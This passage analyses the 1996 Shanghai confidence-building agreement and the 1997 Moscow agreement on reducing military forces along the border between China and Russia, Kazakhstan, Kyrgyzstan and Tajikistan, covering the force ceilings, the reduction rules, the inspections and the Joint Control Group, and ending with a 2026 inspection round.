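A low cap on exercises suited both sides. China had poor supply lines in Xinjiang, so a large exercise there would have worried it more than one in the east, where the terrain favored it. The Central Asian states gave up little, since the 1997 agreement allows them 90 tanks in total, hardly enough for an exercise much larger than the cap.

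If satellites or border posts detect 200 tanks on manoeuvres in the western zone, a simple ban lets the other side object at once, without asking whether it missed a notice. But an exercise of 5,000 troops looks much like one of 4,000, and there is no declared figure to compare it with. The ban also removes a reason for officers to meet. Chinese and Kazakh officers can still visit each other's exercises, but only under a general article on military contacts that makes every invitation voluntary.

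### Warships on the border rivers

Article 7 covers river warships, which mattered on the Amur and Ussuri because the border follows both rivers for long distances. Its limits are stricter than those for land forces. Naval combat vessels may enter the zone only temporarily. They may do so to help after a natural disaster or to pass through without causing damage, but any other purpose requires the other side's prior agreement. Each side may have at most four such vessels in the zone at a time.

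Russia received two exceptions. Its vessels may enter the eastern part for repair, upgrading, disarmament, scrapping or conversion to civilian use at the shipyards of Khabarovsk, Blagoveshchensk or elsewhere, and they may take part in national holiday celebrations in those two cities. Both cities are on the Amur, within sight or easy reach of China. Without the exceptions, Russia would have needed Chinese consent to repair a gunboat in its own shipyard or to include one in a holiday celebration.

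A side that sends in a vessel must notify the other through diplomats or border representatives, giving its purpose, type, hull number, dates and exact location. The English UN text requires this notice "within a period of seven days", which could be read as seven days after the vessel arrives. This wording is almost certainly a mistake, because the French version, the United Nations' *Lettre datée du 13 mai 1996, adressée au Secrétaire général* (1996), has "at least seven days in advance", and the Kazakh law also requires notice seven days ahead. In an emergency, the seven-day requirement does not apply, but the side must still give notice before the vessel arrives.

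These rules apply only to the navies. They exempt the border troops' patrol boats, which were probably the vessels people on the other bank saw most often.

### Accidents and contacts

Article 8 deals with careless or accidental harm. Troops near the border must take care that their lasers do not injure people or damage equipment on the other side. When they practise jamming on their own radio networks, the interference must not harm the neighbour's networks. In live-fire exercises, they must prevent bullets, shells and missiles from landing across the border.

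If a military activity causes an accident, the side responsible must stop the activity, explain what happened and pay for the damage. Members of the Joint Party are individually liable for such damage. If a Tajik shell destroyed a Chinese building, for example, Tajikistan alone would owe compensation.

Articles 10 to 12 cover everyday relations. Commanders and specialists from neighbouring military districts are to visit one another, exchange experience of training and military construction, and cooperate on supplies such as food and clothing. Border troops are to work together against illegal activity and warn each other of natural disasters, epidemics and animal diseases. They must not treat people who cross the border illegally inhumanely or roughly. The agreement also mentions sports competitions and holiday celebrations. These provisions do not limit military activity, but officers who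 know each other may find it easier to clear up a misunderstanding before it reaches the two capitals.

Experts from the five states may meet to discuss how the agreement is working, but only if both sides agree. The capitals take turns hosting these meetings. The 1996 text creates no permanent body to supervise the agreement.

### Questions and doubts

If something near the border is unclear, or one side suspects the other of a breach, Article 9 provides a procedure:

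1. The worried side sends a request for information through diplomatic channels.
2. The other side must answer within seven days, or within two in an emergency.
3. If the answer does not settle the matter, the worried side may ask again or propose a meeting. The two sides must agree on where to hold it.
4. The side under question may invite the other to visit the area. It decides whether to do so, how many people may come and on what conditions, and it pays for the visit on its territory.

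The 1996 agreement firmly requires only an answer, and it sets no standard for that answer, no deadline for the meeting and no fallback if the sides cannot agree on a venue. It also gives neither side a right of inspection, which came only with the 1997 agreement.

If Russia detected a large concentration of Chinese troops on 1 June and asked about it that day without treating it as an emergency, China would have until 8 June to reply. If the reply was vague and Russia asked again the same day, a second answer would presumably be due by 15 June. By then the troops could have finished an exercise and gone home without Russia having seen anything on the ground. The procedure can clear up an honest misunderstanding but cannot expose a government that wants to hide something, though repeated evasive answers would at least be a warning sign.

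Most of Article 9 closely resembles a procedure in the 1992 Vienna Document. Both provide for a question, an answer, a meeting and a visit at the host's discretion. The European procedure is stricter. States must reply within 48 hours and meet within 48 hours of a request, and if they cannot agree on a place, they meet at a permanent conflict prevention centre. A host that offers a visit is also supposed to make it useful to the visitors.

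European states could also demand an inspection of a specific area where they suspected a large military activity. The host had to accept within 24 hours and let the inspectors into the country within 36 hours of the request. Each state had to accept up to three of these inspections a year. The five states adopted the voluntary visit but not the compulsory inspection.

### The signing and its reception

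The five presidents signed the agreement on 26 April 1996 in a televised ceremony at the Shanghai Exhibition Center. (The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Summit meetings among China, Russia, Kazakstan, Kirghistan and Tajikistan* gives 25 April, but the treaty is dated the 26th.) According to RFE/RL, Yeltsin called the signing an "epic event, achieved after more than five years of serious work". He also claimed that this was the first time countries in this part of the world had made concrete commitments not to use force against each other. Jiang was more restrained, saying that all five countries were busy building their economies and wanted good relations with their neighbours.

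President Nursultan Nazarbayev of Kazakhstan praised the agreement's unusual geographic reach, and President Askar Akayev of Kyrgyzstan called it a first step towards a broad security and economic alliance, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Cooperation Pact Signed by Russia, China*. The leaders presented it as a model for other countries in Asia and the Pacific. Alexander Panov, the Russian deputy foreign minister, said it would lay the basis for a security mechanism in that region, according to the Jamestown Foundation. The leaders also insisted that their cooperation threatened nobody, and under Article 14 the agreement is not directed against third countries.

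Yeltsin had domestic reasons to make the event look important. He faced a difficult presidential election on 16 June against the Communist leader Gennady Zyuganov, and the visit helped him answer the charge that he had neglected Russia's old allies to please the West. But it also caused him trouble at home. In April Major-General Valery Rozov, a senior Russian negotiator, had resigned in protest at the transfer of land to China under the 1991 boundary agreement.

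The agreement banned new units within 10 km of the border, but units already there could stay. Between 10 and 100 km, each side could station as many troops as it liked. Some press coverage made the agreement sound much more radical. RFE/RL reported that it would demilitarise nearly 8,000 km of border, and that armies would withdraw from a band on each side that only border guards would patrol. The agreement contains no such withdrawal, and the nearest provision is the ban on new units.

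The mistake may have come from a summary that dropped the word "new". The UN's French translation also drops it, which would close the 10-kilometre strip to all combat units except border guards. But only the Russian and Chinese texts are authoritative, and the English translation and the Kazakh law both limit the ban to new units. The 1997 agreement also left troops where they were, which would make little sense if the armies had just promised to leave the strip.

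The Los Angeles Times also wrote of "border demilitarization" and listed a duty to redirect weapons aimed at the other signatories. No article of the agreement contains such a duty. The claim may come from the promise Yeltsin and Jiang made in 1994 to stop aiming nuclear missiles at each other's countries. The newspaper also reported that naval patrol boats would receive "immediate access" for disaster relief or repairs, but Article 7 mainly keeps warships out and normally requires a week's notice.

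Its description of the agreement as a non-aggression pact is easier to defend, and Panov used almost the same words. In the preamble, the parties confirm that they will not use or threaten force against each other and renounce unilateral military superiority. The binding promise in Article 1 is narrower and applies only to forces stationed in the border area. Taken literally, it would not cover an attack by bombers or missiles based deep inside a party's territory, though such an attack would obviously violate the preamble and the UN Charter.

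In August 1996, Transitions Online (1996) called the signing a major step towards resolving a key Asian security problem. *Peking agrees border treaty* (Poole, 1996), published in The Independent, was the most accurate account of the day. It reported that neighbours would tell each other about their forces and troop movements within 100 km of the border on each side, and that talks on cutting those forces had not yet finished.

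## The 1997 agreement and its ceilings on troops and weapons

The talks on cuts ended within a year of the Shanghai summit. Jiang made a state visit to Moscow in April 1997, and on 23 April he and Yeltsin issued a joint declaration on international relations. The next day, the presidents of Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Tajikistan joined them in the Kremlin, and the five signed the 1997 agreement, according to Our China Story.

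RFE/RL (1997) reported that Yeltsin called the agreement a "breakthrough" for the Asia-Pacific region, while Jiang called it the region's first treaty on reducing military forces. *China-Russia Border Pact Approved* (1997), an Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times, presented the treaty as a counter to NATO's expansion. The treaty limits no forces in Europe, so it could counter that expansion only indirectly, by keeping the border with China calm and letting Russia pay more attention to its western one.

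The Jamestown Foundation noted that the public learned little about the agreement's contents at the time. Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Shen Guofang said that the parties would reduce their border forces to the minimum that good-neighbourly relations required, which repeated the 1989 formula, and would make them purely defensive.

The figures appear in Kazakhstan's ratification law. Zakonpravo.kz's English version, *The ratification of the agreement between the Republic of Kazakhstan*, contains the agreement, its four protocols and a memorandum of the same date. It is a very bad machine translation. For example, it defines a battle tank as having a gun of "at most" 75 mm, where the 1996 annex has "at least", and this would exclude every tank model that one of the protocols lists. The numbers in the ceilings are legible and add up correctly, but the wording is unreliable on legal detail,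 and only the Russian and Chinese texts are authoritative.

### The ceilings

The 1997 agreement counts largely the same things as the data exchange of 1996. Each side may have the following in the 100-kilometre zone:

| Category | Total for each side | Eastern part | Western part | Share of the total for storage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personnel of the army, air force and air-defence aviation | 130,400 | 119,400 | 11,000 | – |
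| Battle tanks | 3,900 | 3,810 | 90 | 850 |
| Armoured combat vehicles | 5,890 | 5,670 | 220 | 1,370 |
| Artillery of 122 mm or more | 4,540 | 4,510 | 30 | 1,550 |
| Tactical missile launchers | 96 | 96 | 0 | 12 |
| Combat aircraft | 290 | 290 | 0 | 0 |
| Combat helicopters | 434 | 434 | 0 | 0 |
| Border troops: personnel | 55,000 | 38,500 | 16,500 | – |
| Border troops: armoured combat vehicles | 820 | 680 | 140 | – |
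| Border troops: combat helicopters | 80 | 70 | 10 | – |

China and the Joint Party have the same ceilings. Each may have up to 130,400 personnel in the zone, with at most 115,400 in the ground forces, 14,100 in the air force and 900 in the air-defence aviation. Border troops raise the total allowed for each side to 185,400.

The ceilings are high. The 3,900 tanks allowed in this one strip of land are nearly a fifth of what the CFE Treaty allowed a whole alliance in Europe. Shen's description, "purely defensive", was generous, because an army with that many tanks near the border does not obviously fit it.

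The agreement allows almost all the troops and weapons to be in the east. The western part has 8 per cent of the permitted troops and 2 per cent of the permitted tanks, and neither side may keep combat aircraft or tactical missiles there. Border troops in the west may outnumber the army by three to two, so the ceilings allow a guarded frontier with a small army behind it.

The agreement also divides weapons between active units and storage. Each side may have 3,050 tanks in units and 850 in storage, with all the stored tanks in the east. About a third of the artillery ceiling is for stored weapons. Stored weapons are a less immediate threat because an army first has to get them ready and find crews. The storage allowance probably suited Russia in particular, because it had inherited large Soviet stocks and many undermanned divisions.

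### One allowance for four states

Russia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Tajikistan, together called the Joint Party, share one set of ceilings. The eastern ceilings do not need to be divided among them, because Russia is the only one of the four that borders China there.

In the western part of the zone, the four former Soviet states share a limit of 11,000 troops, 90 tanks, 220 armoured vehicles and 30 heavy guns. Russia is included because its short stretch of border in the Altai belongs to the western part. Ninety tanks is about the strength of one Soviet-type tank regiment, so if Kazakhstan stationed a whole regiment there, the other three states could not have any tanks in that part. China has the same allowance to itself and could place all 90 tanks opposite any one of the four.

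The agreement sets no national shares. Any such shares would probably be in a separate protocol among the four governments on how they work together to carry out the 1996 and 1997 agreements. The Presidential Library's *On the signing of the protocol* (2018), a Russian catalogue entry, lists a government order of 30 November 2017 to sign amendments to that protocol. The entry gives no figures, so the division remains unclear, but the order shows that the four were still adjusting their arrangements twenty years after the Moscow signing.

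If one of the four states that share a ceiling leaves, the 1997 agreement seems to require new talks on the ceilings and the zone. Otherwise, the remaining three would keep an allowance meant for four. The agreement's first term ran until 31 December 2020, and it renews automatically for five years at a time unless one side objects in advance.

### Temporary increases

A side may exceed its personnel ceiling during a planned replacement of its troops. This accommodates conscript armies, in which new recruits arrive before the older soldiers go home. The side may exceed the ceiling once a year by up to 35 per cent or twice a year by up to 30 per cent, for up to 90 days each time.

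Take a case in which Russia has exactly 119,400 troops in the eastern part and replaces some of them twice a year. If the percentages apply to each part of the border separately, it may go up to 155,220. A lawful year could look like this:

- **On 1 April**, 35,000 recruits arrive, and Russia has 154,400 troops in the eastern part. It informs China of the size of the increase, the reason for it and the planned duration.
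- **By 29 June**, the 90th day, Russia has sent 35,000 older soldiers home and is back at 119,400.
- **On 1 October**, another 35,000 recruits arrive, and Russia informs China again.
- **By 29 December**, it is back at the ceiling.

With a single increase, Russia could go up to 161,190 troops, but only for 90 days. With two increases, the peak would be lower, but Russia could be above its ceiling for 180 days of the year. The yearly data exchange would show neither increase, because it gives the figures for 1 January. China would have to rely on the notices and its own intelligence.

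The risk is smaller than it looks from the percentages, because the ceilings on weapons do not rise. If Russia already had 2,960 tanks in its eastern units, it could not give the extra soldiers its 850 stored tanks without exceeding the limit for units. Such a surge adds riflemen and drivers but no armoured division. If 9,000 or more of the new arrivals entered the zone temporarily as troops, Russia would also have to announce them under the 1996 agreement.

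Weapons that pass through the zone do not count toward the ceilings if they stay for no more than 15 days. Russia had a strong need for this rule because the Trans-Siberian Railway runs through the zone for long stretches. Without it, a trainload of tanks bound for a Pacific port could have put Russia in breach. The ceilings also exclude weapons in production or testing and, apparently, those awaiting disposal.

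The transit rule sets no limit on quantity. An army could therefore move several hundred tanks through the zone in two weeks without breaching a ceiling, although the 1996 agreement would require it to announce a temporary entry of 250 or more.

### What the ceilings leave out

The treaty limits land forces, short-range aviation and anti-aircraft defence but does not affect the strategic missile forces, long-range aviation or the navy, according to Russian government experts quoted by the Interfax news agency. The Indian newspaper Business Standard (1997) carried their remarks the day after the signing.

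One clause of the 1997 agreement seems to forbid the parties to station naval warships in the zone. This would fit the 1996 agreement, which allows such ships to enter only temporarily. But the 1997 agreement sets no ceiling on ships, and the clause probably concerns the rivers, since a ban at sea would have closed Vladivostok, the home port of Russia's Pacific Fleet.

The experts' reference to anti-aircraft defence may be too broad. The agreement covers the *aviation* of the air-defence forces, with a ceiling of only 900 people, so their missile and radar units seem to be outside the limits. The limits also exclude reconnaissance and electronic warfare aircraft, although each side must report their number and location.

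The ceilings are most useful against a surprise ground attack, which was also the main fear on this border from 1969 onwards. A tank division that moves back from 90 to 110 km from the border no longer counts towards them, but it also needs longer to attack. A combat aircraft covers the additional 20 km in a minute or two, so the ceiling of 290 combat aircraft does little to protect either side from an air attack. The ceiling of 96 missile launchers also gives little protection, because a missile with a range of 500 km could reach well into the other country from outside the zone.

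An army might also have tried to evade the limits by handing surplus tanks to a service that the agreement does not cover, or by moving soldiers to the border troops. A badly garbled clause seems to rule this out, at least for the reduction period. The separate ceilings on the border troops also keep a government from turning them into a second army.

### Khabarovsk and Vladivostok

One of the four protocols describes the edge of the zone village by village on both sides of the border. The zone is equally deep on each side, but its effects are very unequal. On the Russian side, it includes Khabarovsk, Vladivostok, Birobidzhan and Belogorsk, and its edge crosses the Trans-Siberian Railway at several points. On the Chinese side, the edge seems to run about 10 km north-east of Jiamusi and 18 km east of Mudanjiang, which would leave both cities just outside the zone.

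Russia obtained two special areas within the zone, while China has none. The one at Khabarovsk starts at the border and encloses the city and its surroundings. Khabarovsk was the headquarters of the Far Eastern Military District. The one at Vladivostok covers some of the offshore islands and the city's peninsula as far north as Artyom.

The troops and weapons in these areas appear to count towards Russia's ceilings, but China is apparently not allowed to inspect them on site. Both the agreement and the protocol on the zone contain a clause to this effect. The rules on short-notice inspections seem to contradict these clauses, because in the translation such inspections "include" the special areas. But the same sentence also "includes" the declared military sites, which have their own type of inspection. Most likely, the original excludes both and the translation reversed the meaning.

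If so, Russia could report 500 tanks at Khabarovsk, and Chinese inspectors would have no right to go and count them. They could check the garrisons elsewhere in the zone, but they could not fully verify the total, because it included the Khabarovsk figure. China could still watch Khabarovsk by other means, since the city is within sight of the border and large numbers of tanks are difficult to hide from satellites.

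The special areas appear to be what was left of the much larger exemptions that Soviet planners sought in 1990. By 1997 Russia had settled for two cities and their surroundings, and it still had to report the forces there.

The protocol also dealt with the unsettled parts of the border. The parties drew the edge of the zone on maps at a scale of 1:1,000,000 and agreed to correct it once they had settled the boundary. It seems that neither side may cite these maps in a territorial dispute. Otherwise, each delegation would have had a reason to contest lines meant only to show where the military limits applied.

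### Getting rid of the surplus

Each side had 24 months after the agreement entered into force to reduce its forces to its ceilings. For troops, it could disband units, cut their authorised strength or move them out of the zone. The protocol on reductions gives a longer list of methods for weapons, similar to the one in the CFE Treaty. A side could destroy weapons, convert them to civilian use, put them on display, turn them into training aids, use them as targets or move them out of the zone.

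The protocol allows withdrawal, which China had opposed in 1990, but caps it. The following percentages refer to the weapons that a side has to remove, and those for aircraft and helicopters are the least certain because the translation confuses the two:

| Category | May leave the zone | May go to civilian use |
|---|---|---|
| Battle tanks | 40% | 5% |
| Armoured combat vehicles | 95% | 10% |
| Artillery | 40% | 10% (rocket launchers only) |
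| Tactical missile launchers | 50% | 40% |
| Combat aircraft | 90% | – |
| Combat helicopters | 20% | – |

A side may also put up to 1 per cent on display and use up to 3 per cent for training. If Russia had a surplus of 1,000 tanks, and all these percentages applied to it, Russia could move 400 out of the zone, convert 50, exhibit 10 and give 30 to training schools. It would have to destroy the other 510 or use them up as targets.

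China therefore got much of what it wanted on tanks and artillery, the weapons that matter most for seizing ground. It got very little on armoured carriers, since Russia could put nearly all the surplus on trains. Withdrawn weapons apparently must be moved a considerable distance from the zone, but the text gives no figure in kilometres. The owner must tell the other side 30 days before the weapons leave.

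The rules for destroying weapons are meant to make repair pointless. To scrap a tank, workers cut a section out of the ring on which the turret turns, then either cut away the parts of the hull that hold the drive or the engine, or saw the hull into two or more pieces. They can instead blow up the tank if the explosion breaks, cracks or bends the hull and turret badly enough. Combat aircraft must end up in three pieces, and helicopters must lose their tails. A tank lost in an accident also counts as a reduction if its owner reports the accident.

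### Did the ceilings force real cuts?

The parties keep their holdings secret, and the American estimates of the 1970s and 1980s cover much larger areas than the zone, so there is no baseline from which to calculate the cuts. The available evidence suggests that the size of the cuts differed between Russia and China.

The agreement probably required Russia to cut its forces in the east. If the 15 per cent cut expected in the FAS summary refers to troops, and if Russia went down exactly to the eastern ceiling of 119,400, it had about 140,000 troops there beforehand and had to remove about 21,000. The detailed rules on scrapping weapons also suggest that the negotiators expected at least one country to have a surplus, although they could have copied these rules from Europe as a precaution.

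Yet 21,000 is small compared with the roughly 200,000 troops that Gorbachev promised in 1988 to cut from the "eastern" USSR. That region is much larger than the zone, but it seems likely that most of the reduction on the Russian side had happened, or at least begun, before the five countries agreed to ceilings. If so, the main achievement of the 1997 agreement was to prevent a return to the old levels.

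The ceilings seem to have required almost nothing of China in the east. The protocol on reductions lists the types of weapons that each side had in the zone. The Joint Party's list includes five families of tanks, from the light PT-76 to the modern T-80, as well as Scud-type missiles and attack helicopters. China's entry is "none" for tanks, tactical missile launchers and combat helicopters. Its list consists of an armoured carrier, a few types of howitzer and rocket launcher, and some ageing aircraft.

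Zakonpravo.kz may have garbled some of the model names, but it probably did not misread the word "no" after "tanks". The word also fits American estimates of how far from the border China kept its main units. China could therefore comply with the ceiling of 3,900 tanks without scrapping any, and the agreement formally gave it the right to move that many up to a border where it had none.

That would have been an odd result for a treaty on reductions, and the parties addressed it in a memorandum they signed the same day. China apparently promised not to increase its forces in the eastern part of the zone after the agreement entered into force. The Joint Party made a similar promise, most likely for the western part. RFE/RL (1997) had reported in February that Yeltsin's letters to the Central Asian leaders stressed an agreement not to deploy additional forces along the borders. The memorandum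 probably incorporates that agreement. It is confidential by its own terms, but its text is published at the end of the Kazakh law.

Under the memorandum, the table's equal ceilings applied differently to China and Russia in the east. China was limited to what it had there when the agreement took effect, and the published ceiling was its maximum in an emergency. Russia's limit was the ceiling itself. Russia therefore came down to the ceiling, while China promised to stay below it.

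The situation may have been reversed in the west. If the Joint Party was the side that promised not to build up its forces there, it presumably had fewer troops than the ceiling of 11,000 allowed, while China was near or above it. China may then have had to withdraw some soldiers from the border strip in Xinjiang. This is an inference from a damaged text, and any withdrawal would have been small.

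Under an exception to both promises, a side may increase its forces up to the ceilings while exceptional circumstances at home or abroad threaten its security and stability. It must give the other side the reasons and the numbers, and it may not direct the increase against the other side. It seems not to need the other side's consent, so each government decides for itself when circumstances are exceptional.

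## Data exchange, inspections and the Joint Control Group

Under the 1996 agreement, the two sides exchange yearly totals and may ask questions, but their officers can inspect each other's forces only "upon invitation", according to UN Peacemaker's *Agreement between Russia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Tajikistan and China on Confidence Building*. The 1997 agreement is much stricter, with Articles 9 and 10 and separate protocols on information and inspection requiring each side to declare its forces unit by unit and let the other side's officers in to check.

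Some details of both protocols are uncertain because of the poor machine translation on Zakonpravo.kz.

### What each side declares

The declaration covers the same forces in the 100-kilometre zone as the 1996 data exchange. It lists every unit from the regiment upwards, as well as separate battalions and squadrons, which do not belong to a regiment. Each side fills in five tables:

| Table | Contents |
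|---|---|
| Structure | Each unit's registration number, name and next higher command |
| Strength | Each unit's location with coordinates, number of personnel, and number of tanks, armoured vehicles, heavy guns, missile launchers, aircraft and helicopters |
| Storage sites | Name, coordinates, and stored weapons by category and type |
| Reduction sites | The same details for places where the side scraps or converts surplus weapons |
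| Sites open to inspection | Location, personnel and weapons, and the border crossing through which inspectors will arrive |

Figures for individual units make up for the main weakness of the 1996 forms, which give only totals. The total now has to equal the sum of the unit figures, and inspectors can visit a unit and count. To hide 100 tanks, a government has to leave out a unit or falsify the figures for at least one.

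The deadlines are the same as for the 1996 totals, with a new declaration every December. The two sides also report changes in their units at meetings of the Joint Control Group, normally twice a year. If a division moves into the zone in February, the other side should hear about it at the next meeting, without waiting for the December declaration.

The parties also exchanged technical data and black-and-white photographs of every type of weapon they had in the zone. The photographs show each weapon from three angles, next to a scale marked in half-metres. A Chinese officer who had never seen a Russian T-80 tank could use them to tell it from a T-72.

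The parties send the declarations through diplomatic channels or another agreed channel. The receiving side may ask for more information or an explanation. The secrecy rule is the same as in the 1996 agreement, except that it also covers everything inspectors learn.

### Who may inspect, and how often

The right to inspect belongs to the two sides, China and the Joint Party. Tajikistan has no inspection quota of its own, and Russia cannot use the agreement to inspect Kazakhstan, because all three belong to the Joint Party.

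Each side may carry out four inspections a year, two in the eastern part of the border and two in the western part, for a total of eight. During the 24 months of reductions, the limit was three per side in each part, for a total of 12. China Military Online's *China, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Russia, Tajikistan co-organize first round of border disarmament compliance* (2026) describes four rounds a year with eight inspections, which matches the present quota.

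How many sites this allows is less clear. One clause lets a team check up to three sites on a visit, while another seems to count each site as a separate inspection. Depending on which applies, each side can inspect between four and 12 of the other's sites a year.

Each side keeps a list of up to 100 inspectors, with their passport details, and may update it once a year. The other side can object to anyone on the list within 30 days of receiving it. Inspectors have most diplomatic immunities, so the host cannot arrest them for what they see.

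A side that wants to inspect gives at least ten days' notice. The notice lists the border crossing, the time of arrival, the names of the inspectors and, it seems, the registration numbers of the units they will visit. The host confirms within three days. It cannot refuse an inspection of a declared site and can postpone one only in case of *force majeure* (an event outside its control, such as a flood).

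Ten days' notice of an inspection is much longer than the 36 hours under the European rules of 1992. If the host on the Chinese border also learns which unit the team will visit, it has time to move surplus tanks elsewhere, although satellites might detect the trains carrying them.

### What inspectors may see

An inspection team has at most seven members. Escorts meet it at the border, choose the route and stay with it until it leaves. The inspectors may bring maps, binoculars, cameras, tape measures, torches, compasses and portable computers, but the escorts check these items first and may hold any they consider unsuitable. The journey from the border crossing to the site should take no more than 12 hours, or 18 if the site is hard to reach. The inspecting side pays for travel to the crossing, and the host pays for everything after that.

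At the site, the host gives the team a scale plan showing the boundaries and the buildings with large entrances. A briefing of up to an hour follows. The escorts explain the safety rules and any difference between the forces present and those in the last declaration. They must also point out weapons on the site that belong to another unit.

The team may then walk through the site and enter buildings that could contain limited weapons. It may look into aircraft shelters and get close enough to a weapon to identify it by eye. It may not enter a building if all the entrances are less than two metres wide, and the host may refuse to open containers smaller than two metres. These limits suit a treaty about large weapons, since a tank is more than three metres wide, though a heavy mortar might fit through a door narrower than two metres.

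The host may also cover sensitive equipment and declare parts of the site off limits, although it should do so as little as possible. The escorts then have to tell the inspectors, who cannot check for themselves, whether there are any weapons subject to the limits inside, and if so, how many and of what type.

Inspectors may photograph weapons only to record those standing in the open or to document a question that the visit has not settled.

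Before leaving, the inspection team writes a report on the personnel and weapons it found. The escorts may add written comments, apparently within two hours. The leaders of the inspectors and the escorts sign two copies, and each side keeps one. If the leaders disagree about what the team found, the report can include both versions and a photograph, but neither leader can overrule the other.

Inspectors had additional rights during the reductions. The owner had to give 45 days' notice before it began scrapping weapons at a site. Inspectors could record the factory serial numbers beforehand and later compare them with the scrapped vehicles and the site's register, so the owner could not count the same wreck twice.

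### Inspections on request

Each side may also inspect places where the other has declared nothing, but only to clear up a question about compliance. The inspecting side marks out an area of up to 16 square kilometres, no more than 6 km across, by giving the coordinates of at least four points.

The side requesting the inspection must first ask the other side for an explanation, much as under the 1996 procedure for handling doubts. The other side has seven days to reply. If the reply does not resolve the matter, the inspection can go ahead, and the protocol contains no clear right to refuse it. The two special areas at Khabarovsk and Vladivostok are probably exempt.

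Suppose that on 1 March Chinese satellites photograph 60 tanks in a Russian forest where no unit should be. The procedure could take the following course:

1. **On 1 March**, China asks Russia about the tanks.
2. **By 8 March**, Russia replies that they are scrap.
3. **On 8 March**, China finds the answer unconvincing and gives notice of an inspection, with the coordinates of the forest.
4. **On 18 March**, the inspectors reach the border crossing. They arrive at the forest that day or the next.

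The tanks have had more than two weeks to leave. China has used one of its two inspections in the eastern part for that year, and if it had used both, it would have to wait until January. The procedure is too slow to stop an attack. It works better against a permanent breach, such as an undeclared depot, whose buildings, roads and guards are hard to remove in 17 days.

### The Joint Control Group

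Article 10 of the 1997 agreement creates the Joint Control Group, and a section of the inspection protocol sets out its work. The group's members are diplomats and military experts from the two sides. It meets twice a year, unless the sides agree otherwise, and they seem to take turns as host and chair. Either side can call an extra meeting, which must take place within 15 days. A meeting may last up to 15 days.

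The group discusses how the parties are complying, questions of interpretation, and disputes that come up during inspections. It also agrees on the format of inspection reports, can change the percentages of surplus weapons that may go to civilian use, and considers new methods of scrapping weapons. Until the sides accept a new method, the old ones remain in force.

The Joint Control Group's decision rule is illegible in the translation. The rule probably matters little in practice, because a vote between two sides can end only in agreement or a tie. The protocol gives the group no recognisable power to declare a breach, order an inspection or punish anyone. If the two sides cannot settle a dispute in the group, they can take it to their governments or, as a last resort, leave the agreement.

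The group may have more influence on routine work. In June 2026 an officer responsible for an inspected Chinese unit said the unit had trained its staff and organised the visit in line with the group's 50th meeting, according to *中哈吉俄塔共同组织年度首轮边境裁军履约视察* (2026) in PLA Daily, the newspaper of the Chinese armed forces. Fifty meetings at two a year would take 25 years, so the group seems to have kept fairly close to its schedule.

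The inspection protocol applies to forces added under the confidential memorandum, so an increase could also give inspectors more to check. If the normal quota is not enough, the two sides can apparently agree on more inspections, but neither can demand them.

### An inspection in May and June 2026

In the first round of 2026, from 27 May to 4 June, each side carried out one inspection in the eastern part. PLA Daily described both inspections.

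A team of nine from Russia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Tajikistan entered China through Tongjiang, a river port in the north-east, with Chinese escorts. A lieutenant colonel from the Russian defence ministry led the team, which spent three days inspecting a patrol-boat unit of an army border-defence brigade. Chinese officers first explained where the unit was stationed, how its barracks were laid out and how many of its personnel were present. The inspectors then went through the equipment stores and the barracks. They praised China's compliance and signed the report.

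Nine Chinese officers then crossed into Russia at Nizhneleninskoye, on the Amur, and inspected an air-defence missile brigade at Birobidzhan. They found that its weapons, personnel and positions complied with the agreements. Shi's *Chinese military team inspects Russian bases as Putin hails ‘natural allies’* cites Russia's TASS news agency, which dated the visit to 2–3 June and reported that the Chinese delegation confirmed Russia's full compliance. According to Pravda.Ru, a less reliable Russian outlet that calls the unit a regiment, the leader of the Chinese team signed a report there too.

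The programme also included discussions, visits to other troops and border cities, and cultural and sports events. These activities are not needed for an inspection, but they let officers from the two sides spend several days together, which the 1996 agreement is also meant to encourage.

Neither visit tested the most important ceilings. The 1997 agreement sets no limit on patrol boats, and an air-defence missile brigade is unlikely to have surplus tanks. The inspectors could check the number of soldiers and any armoured vehicles. The choice of Birobidzhan suggests that inspections cover at least some missile units, perhaps because the brigade belongs to the ground forces, whose personnel count towards the ceiling.

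The two favourable verdicts are weak evidence of compliance, because they come from the armed forces concerned and the secrecy rule keeps the counts out of the press. They are much better evidence that both sides still admit inspectors. They also make it possible to compare some of the translated rules with practice:

| Rule | Translated text | Practice or other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly quota | Two inspections by each side in each part of the border | Confirmed: eight inspections a year |
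| Signed report | Both leaders sign | Signing confirmed, though only the inspecting side's signature is mentioned |
| Notice | Ten days | No confirmation |
| Naming the site in advance | Apparently in the notice | Uncertain: another clause may let inspectors name the first site within an hour of reaching the crossing |
| Team size | At most seven | Both teams in 2026 had nine |
| Time at one site | Apparently at most 24 hours | Three days at the patrol-boat unit |
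| Gap between two teams in the same part | "Not more than" 30 days | No confirmation; "not less than" would make more sense |

None of the reports explains the differences. The parties may have changed the limits on team size and inspection length since 1997, or the nine may have included interpreters who did not count as inspectors. The three days may also have included briefings and social events.

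### What the system can detect

Inspections are best at finding errors in the figures for declared units. Suppose Russia declares 31 tanks for a regiment and Chinese inspectors count 45. The escorts may explain that the extra 14 belong to a neighbouring regiment and are there for repairs. The inspectors can check this against the neighbouring regiment's declared total and may be able to visit that regiment on the same trip. A lie about one regiment therefore tends to require a lie about another, and the figures become harder to keep consistent as more units are involved.

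The small quota limits how often this can happen. The number of declared sites is secret, but suppose there are 100 on one side in the eastern part and five of them have false figures. If inspectors choose two at random each year, they have about a 10 per cent chance of visiting at least one of the five. Over ten years, the chance rises to about 64 per cent. If a team can check three sites per visit, the chance in a single year is about 27 per cent. Inspectors would also have to recognise the error, and ten days' notice may give the host time to correct it.

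Soldiers are harder to count than tanks because some are on leave, in hospital or on exercises, and they have no serial numbers to check. Inspectors can therefore conclude little from a discrepancy of 200 soldiers on the day of a visit, but they would have reason to ask about a discrepancy of 14 tanks.

Undeclared units are the most serious gap in the inspection system inside the zone. Routine inspections go only to sites that the host has declared. Inspections on request can go elsewhere, but each covers at most 16 square kilometres. FAS gives the border's length as more than 7,000 km, which makes the zone on each side roughly 700,000 square kilometres, so a team would have to know where to look before it set out.

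Satellites and other intelligence can provide that knowledge. They can cover the whole zone repeatedly, without notice, and show new barracks, rail traffic or rows of vehicles. Inspectors can look inside buildings, identify the unit and ask whether its tanks are in service or in storage. The two methods work best together, and the CFE Treaty was designed to use both. FAS's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on Inspection* says the European inspections work in conjunction with data exchange and "national technical means", the usual term for satellites and a state's other technical intelligence.

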